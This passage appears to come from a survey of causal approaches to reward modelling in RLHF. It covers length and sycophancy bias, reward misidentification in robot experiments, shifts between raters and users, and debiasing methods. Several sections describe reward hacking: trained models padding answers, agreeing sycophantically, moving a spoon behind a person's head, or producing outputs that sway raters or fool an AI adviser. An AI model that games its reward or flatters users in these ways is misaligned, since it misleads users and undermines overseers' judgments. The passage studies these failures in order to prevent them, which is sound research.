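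Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, draw a causal graph of this situation. The prompt and the answers affect how much the person values each answer, and those values determine which answer they choose. Another variable, such as the person's objective or expertise, can affect both the prompt and how much they value each answer.

A reward model can accurately predict which answers a rater will pick and still be wrong about what she wants. Suppose a rater wants correct answers and would say that she doesn't care about length, but long answers impress her. Her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with 2 points for being correct and 1 point for every 100 words. She picks a correct answer over an equally long wrong one 88% of the time, but if the wrong answer is 400 words longer, she picks the wrong one 88% of the time.

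A reward model that learned these points exactly would predict her verdicts as well as possible. It would also give the long wrong answer a higher score, and a language model trained on its scores would learn to pad. Collecting more of her verdicts wouldn't help, because the reward model already predicts them correctly. Length is a cause of her verdicts but has nothing to do with what she wants, so it counts as a spurious feature only if the target is what she wants.

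Her verdicts can't even show that length misleads her, because someone who really values long answers could give the same verdicts. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that telling the two apart requires an assumption or some evidence beyond the verdicts.

Hired raters add another step because they judge answers to other people's prompts. They have to guess what the prompt's writer meant, just as an annotator reading a handwritten digit has to guess which digit was intended.

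### Four shifts

Four changes are especially important for reward models:

| Shift | What changes in the causal graph | P(verdict ∣ prompt, answers) |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | The distribution of prompts | Stays the same if the prompts come from people with the same wants |
| New users | The distribution of wants, which affects prompts and verdicts | Changes unless the model knows the relevant wants |
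| Raters who judge differently | The mechanism that produces verdicts | Changes |
| A language model trained against the reward model | The distribution of answers to each prompt | Stays the same unless the answers influence the raters |

New prompts and new answers are covariate shifts when the task is to predict raters' verdicts, provided those conditions hold. New users are a label shift when the task is to infer what users want. Raters who judge differently are a mechanism shift for both tasks.

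Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of medical experts shows why a reward model can become less accurate when its users change. Experts ask more questions about niche topics and are more likely to prefer technical answers. Suppose experts pick the technical answer 90% of the time and other people pick it 20% of the time. If experts ask 80% of the questions about a rare disease, users pick the technical answer in 76% of comparisons. If other people start asking half of these questions, that share falls to 55%, although nobody's taste has changed. A reward model given the user's expertise as an input would stay accurate, like the diagnostic model given the patient's age.

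### Training against the score

An early study of the last shift used simulated robots instead of language models. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on about 52,000 comparisons for each of three tasks. They used a known "true" reward to decide which of two recordings was better, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one:

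| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the unsuccessful robot's behaviour above the successful robot's, so poor maximization of the learned reward does not explain the failures.

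In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon in front of the person's face. The reward model learned to give higher rewards for smaller signed distances between spoon and mouth, when it should have ignored the sign. If positions in front of the mouth are positive, the learned rule and the correct one both give a spoon at 2 cm a higher reward than one at 10 cm, so comparisons in front of the face can't distinguish them. But the learned rule also gives a spoon at −10 cm a higher reward than one at 0 cm, which rewards the robot for moving the spoon behind the person's head.

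In this study, the true reward produced the verdicts, so verdicts and wants agreed, and the rule that produced the verdicts never changed. Predicting them was therefore a cause-to-effect task under covariate shift. It failed for the reason that Spencer and colleagues gave for the brake light: the reward model hadn't learned the unchanged P(Y | X) for positions behind the head. Training against a reward model makes this weakness particularly dangerous because, unlike an ordinary covariate shift such as an outbreak, it searches for behaviour that the model overrates.

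Robots did much better at the reaching task when Tien and colleagues removed spurious inputs, such as joint angles, that the true reward didn't depend on. Held-out accuracy poorly predicted how well the robots would do, as it did for the imitation learners that copied the previous action. Some reward models with over 99% accuracy on held-out comparisons still produced bad behaviour.

Optimization can also change the rater. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, point out that people have to see a system's output before they judge it, so the output can affect how they judge. For example, a recommender system might get more "likes" by making its users more emotional. A change in the answers could then change P(verdict | answers), which violates independence of mechanisms. Ward and colleagues discuss giving the rater a second AI system as an adviser, but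 training would then also favour outputs that fool the adviser. They identify which causal paths make this possible but don't measure how often it happens.

### What a reward model needs to generalize

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask when a reward model can predict how people would judge answers that nobody showed them. Three assumptions are enough:

- **Consistency.** The recorded verdict is the one the person would give to that prompt and those answers.
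- **No confounding.** People who see one kind of text don't differ systematically in their preferences from people who see another.
- **Positivity.** Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing in the data.

No dataset comes close to covering every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace positivity with a weaker condition. They assume that a limited set of features, such as truthfulness and tone, determines how much people value an answer, and that every combination of these features can appear. This condition can also fail in practice. For instance, answers to work-related questions are rarely informal, so there may be little evidence about whether people would like informal ones.

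They tested the effect of missing combinations on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers for truthfulness and for following instructions. They computed each verdict from a reward that gave truthfulness a weight of ¼ and following instructions a weight of ¾. They then varied how strongly the two scores were correlated in training, and tested each reward model both on data with the same correlation and on data where the correlation was negative:

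| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so ordinary data may leave a reward model with this weakness.

Truthfulness and instruction-following both cause the verdicts, so removing one would not solve the problem. The model has to learn how to trade them off, and it can learn this only from pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. If the differences between answers on the two features are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% when ρ = 0 but only 14% when ρ = 0.9.

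Another experiment examined confounding, using conversations in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the two groups had written different kinds of prompts. A different research team had added artificial verdicts for the missing combinations, such as how someone who cares about helpfulness would judge answers to a harmful request. These additions let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often a rater's objective matched the type of prompt.

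When the two always matched in training, all three reward models were less than 55% accurate on mismatched examples. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatches. Two designs did better than giving the model the objective as an extra input. One used a shared representation of the text with a separate scoring component for each objective. The other, which did best, also trained the representation to hide the rater's objective.

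Some of the improvement therefore came from better data and some from removing a spurious feature, the type of prompt. All three models received the rater's objective, which is information about intent that developers usually lack. The experiment didn't compare predicting verdicts with inferring wants, so it isn't evidence about the effect of the task's causal direction.

### Length and flattery

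Reward models tend to favour long answers. Kim, Oh and Lee tried to measure how often length alone decides a reward model's preference in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (2026). They took about 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, and used a language model to rewrite the answers at other lengths without changing the content. In 47% of pairs, most of these rewrites reversed the reward model's preference. The figure for all pairs could be much lower, because they had selected pairs where length bias was possible.

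They then retrained a reward model on two kinds of comparison, one that corrected the preferences that had depended on length and one that paired an answer with a worse one of similar length. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, so the new model no longer systematically chose the longer answer but did no better than guessing. Its average accuracy on a general benchmark was also only 51%, up from 49%.

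The effect on a language model trained with the new reward model was larger. In a comparison that adjusts for length, it beat a reference model 37% of the time, up from 19%, and its answers were 45% shorter. This gain came from removing the influence of length, which required deciding in advance that length was a spurious feature.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the penalties of Veitch and colleagues to remove such features without rewriting any answers. Its unconditional penalty corresponds to the marginal penalty in the product-review experiments, and its conditional penalty applies to preferred and rejected answers separately.

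To test how the penalties affect sycophancy, they wrote prompts in which a user suggests an answer but is unsure of it. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer 80% of the time and to the rejected answer 20% of the time. They then trained language models against each reward model and sampled 50 answers per prompt. All 50 were sycophantic for 93% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 63% with the unconditional penalty and 20% with the conditional one.

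The unconditional penalty did not work better here, even though answers cause verdicts, because the researchers used the verdict to decide where to put the phrase. In their dataset, 80% of the answers with the phrase were preferred ones, compared with 20% of those without it. As in the helpfulness example with selection, the unconditional penalty would therefore penalize a model that scored answers only on correctness, and the conditional penalty would not.

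The ranking was different in an experiment on discrimination, which used human preference data without a planted association. The average score for how much gender, race and age affected the language model's decisions was 0.121 with an ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. Results on product and film reviews were mixed. The conditional penalty raised accuracy from 71% to 99% on restaurant reviews that mentioned prices, but lowered it from 74% to 56% on film reviews that mentioned music.

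In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) instead split the representation of a text into a part related to the unwanted feature and a part independent of it, and trained the reward model only on the second part. In a similar flattery test, they varied how often the phrase appeared with the preferred answer. Their method's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 54% for the method of Wang and colleagues and 47% for ordinary training.

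These gains also come from removing a feature that the researchers had named. Ng and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, researchers don't need to name the feature if raters have different biases. Suppose one rater favours long answers and another favours bullet points, but both value correctness. Keeping only what influences both raters would leave correctness. But if every rater favours length, it is impossible to tell from their verdicts whether length is a bias or something they really want.

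### Asking raters for their reasons

A stated reason can provide the missing evidence. If someone picks the longer answer and explains that it was the only correct one, her reason makes it less likely that she wanted length. What she wanted helped cause both her choice and her reason, so the reason is a second effect from which to infer what she wanted.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it. Each preference judgement came with the reason that the cube was larger. The test swapped the colours.

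Their method uses a language model to turn the reason into a direction in the space of the reward model's features. It splits the features of each recording into a part along this direction and a remainder, and trains the reward model to explain the verdict using only the first part. For the picking task, Hwang and colleagues found:

| Training method | Accuracy with the original colours | Accuracy with swapped colours |
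|---|---|---|
| Verdicts from one task | 98% | 54% |
| Verdicts from both tasks | 95% | 60% |
| Verdicts and reasons, without the split | 94% | 62% |
| Verdicts and reasons, with the split | 99% | 82% |

The last method was about 1.5 times as accurate as the first when the colours changed. Its advantage came from the reasons given for the verdicts, which added information about intent. Having the reasons wasn't enough, though, since the third method had them too and barely improved. The last method still reached 78% accuracy when only a quarter of the verdicts came with reasons.

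The experiment favoured the method because only size mattered and a program supplied accurate reasons. A looser version of the method, which lets other features differ more between the two recordings, reached only 63% with swapped colours. Real raters may also give wrong reasons. The rater who likes long answers might sincerely say she chose one because it was more thorough.

### Working back from the answer to the prompt

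In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to using effect-to-cause inference directly. They assume that a prompt contains an intention, which helps cause the answer. They trained a decoder to predict a numerical representation of a prompt from an answer to it, using 20,000 prompts with four answers each. Answers to the same prompt should share its intention but differ in features such as length and tone, so the decoder should learn to ignore those features.

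The decoder's error, s, measures how poorly an answer reflects its prompt. Lu and colleagues add it to the usual training objective:

loss = −log σ((r_c − r_r) + k(s_c − s_r))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), c and r mark the chosen and rejected answers, and k sets the strength of the correction. In effect, the reward model learns the ordinary score minus k times the decoder's error.

The decoder had a lower error for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. But it distinguished preferred from rejected answers only 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing. It helps by making the reward model less sensitive to features that have little to do with the prompt, rather than by identifying which answers people prefer.

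With the best value of k, the decoder raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons, from 83.2% to 86.8%. Another method, which adds artificial comparisons to the training data, reached 85.9%. On a 2-billion-parameter model, that method did slightly better than the decoder.

The larger model also became less biased towards length. When two versions of an answer differed mainly in length, the ordinary reward model scored the shorter one higher about a quarter of the time, while the new model did so about half the time. When one of two long answers drifted off topic, the new model scored the relevant one higher 64% of the time, up from 50%.

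This is weak evidence that causal direction itself improves robustness. The decoder brings in additional training data, but it adds no new information about that user's intent, because the ordinary reward model also receives the prompt. The gain probably comes mainly from suppressing spurious features, which the effect-to-cause step makes possible without anyone having to identify each one. A fair test of direction would train two models on the same data, one to predict verdicts and the other to infer what users want.

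The prompt is also an imperfect guide to what people want. A refusal may be the best answer to a dangerous request, but it reflects the request poorly. To reduce this problem, Lu and colleagues turned the correction off in about 7% of training pairs, but the larger model's accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. They also warn that the decoder may favour an answer that is on topic but false.

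### When ordinary training may be enough

Some developers may only want to predict verdicts, such as which of two answers a company's users will vote for. If those users like long answers, length is a real cause of their votes, and ignoring it would make the predictions worse. Even developers who care about what people want may be wrong to ignore length altogether because, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note, people want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing.

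Their three assumptions also support ordinary training. When the assumptions hold, the average verdict in the data for a given prompt and pair of answers equals the average verdict people would give if someone assigned them those texts at random. A flexible model with enough data could learn these averages without any causal penalty, and the averages will stay correct if the raters are also stable. The experiments fit this view when nothing changes between training and testing. In the picking task, for example, the model trained on verdicts in the ordinary way was 98% accurate until Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours.

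Training a language model against the reward model makes this position harder to defend, because the model's new answers may differ greatly from those the raters saw. Developers can collect raters' judgments of the new answers and retrain the reward model. Tien and colleagues recommend broader data and repeated requests for feedback. Imitation learning benefits in the same way from expert feedback on the situations the learner reaches.

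New human judgments would have helped with the feeding robot, because the first comparisons that included a spoon behind someone's head would have exposed the mistake. But they wouldn't help with the rater who is impressed by long answers, because she would keep choosing longer answers in each new round.
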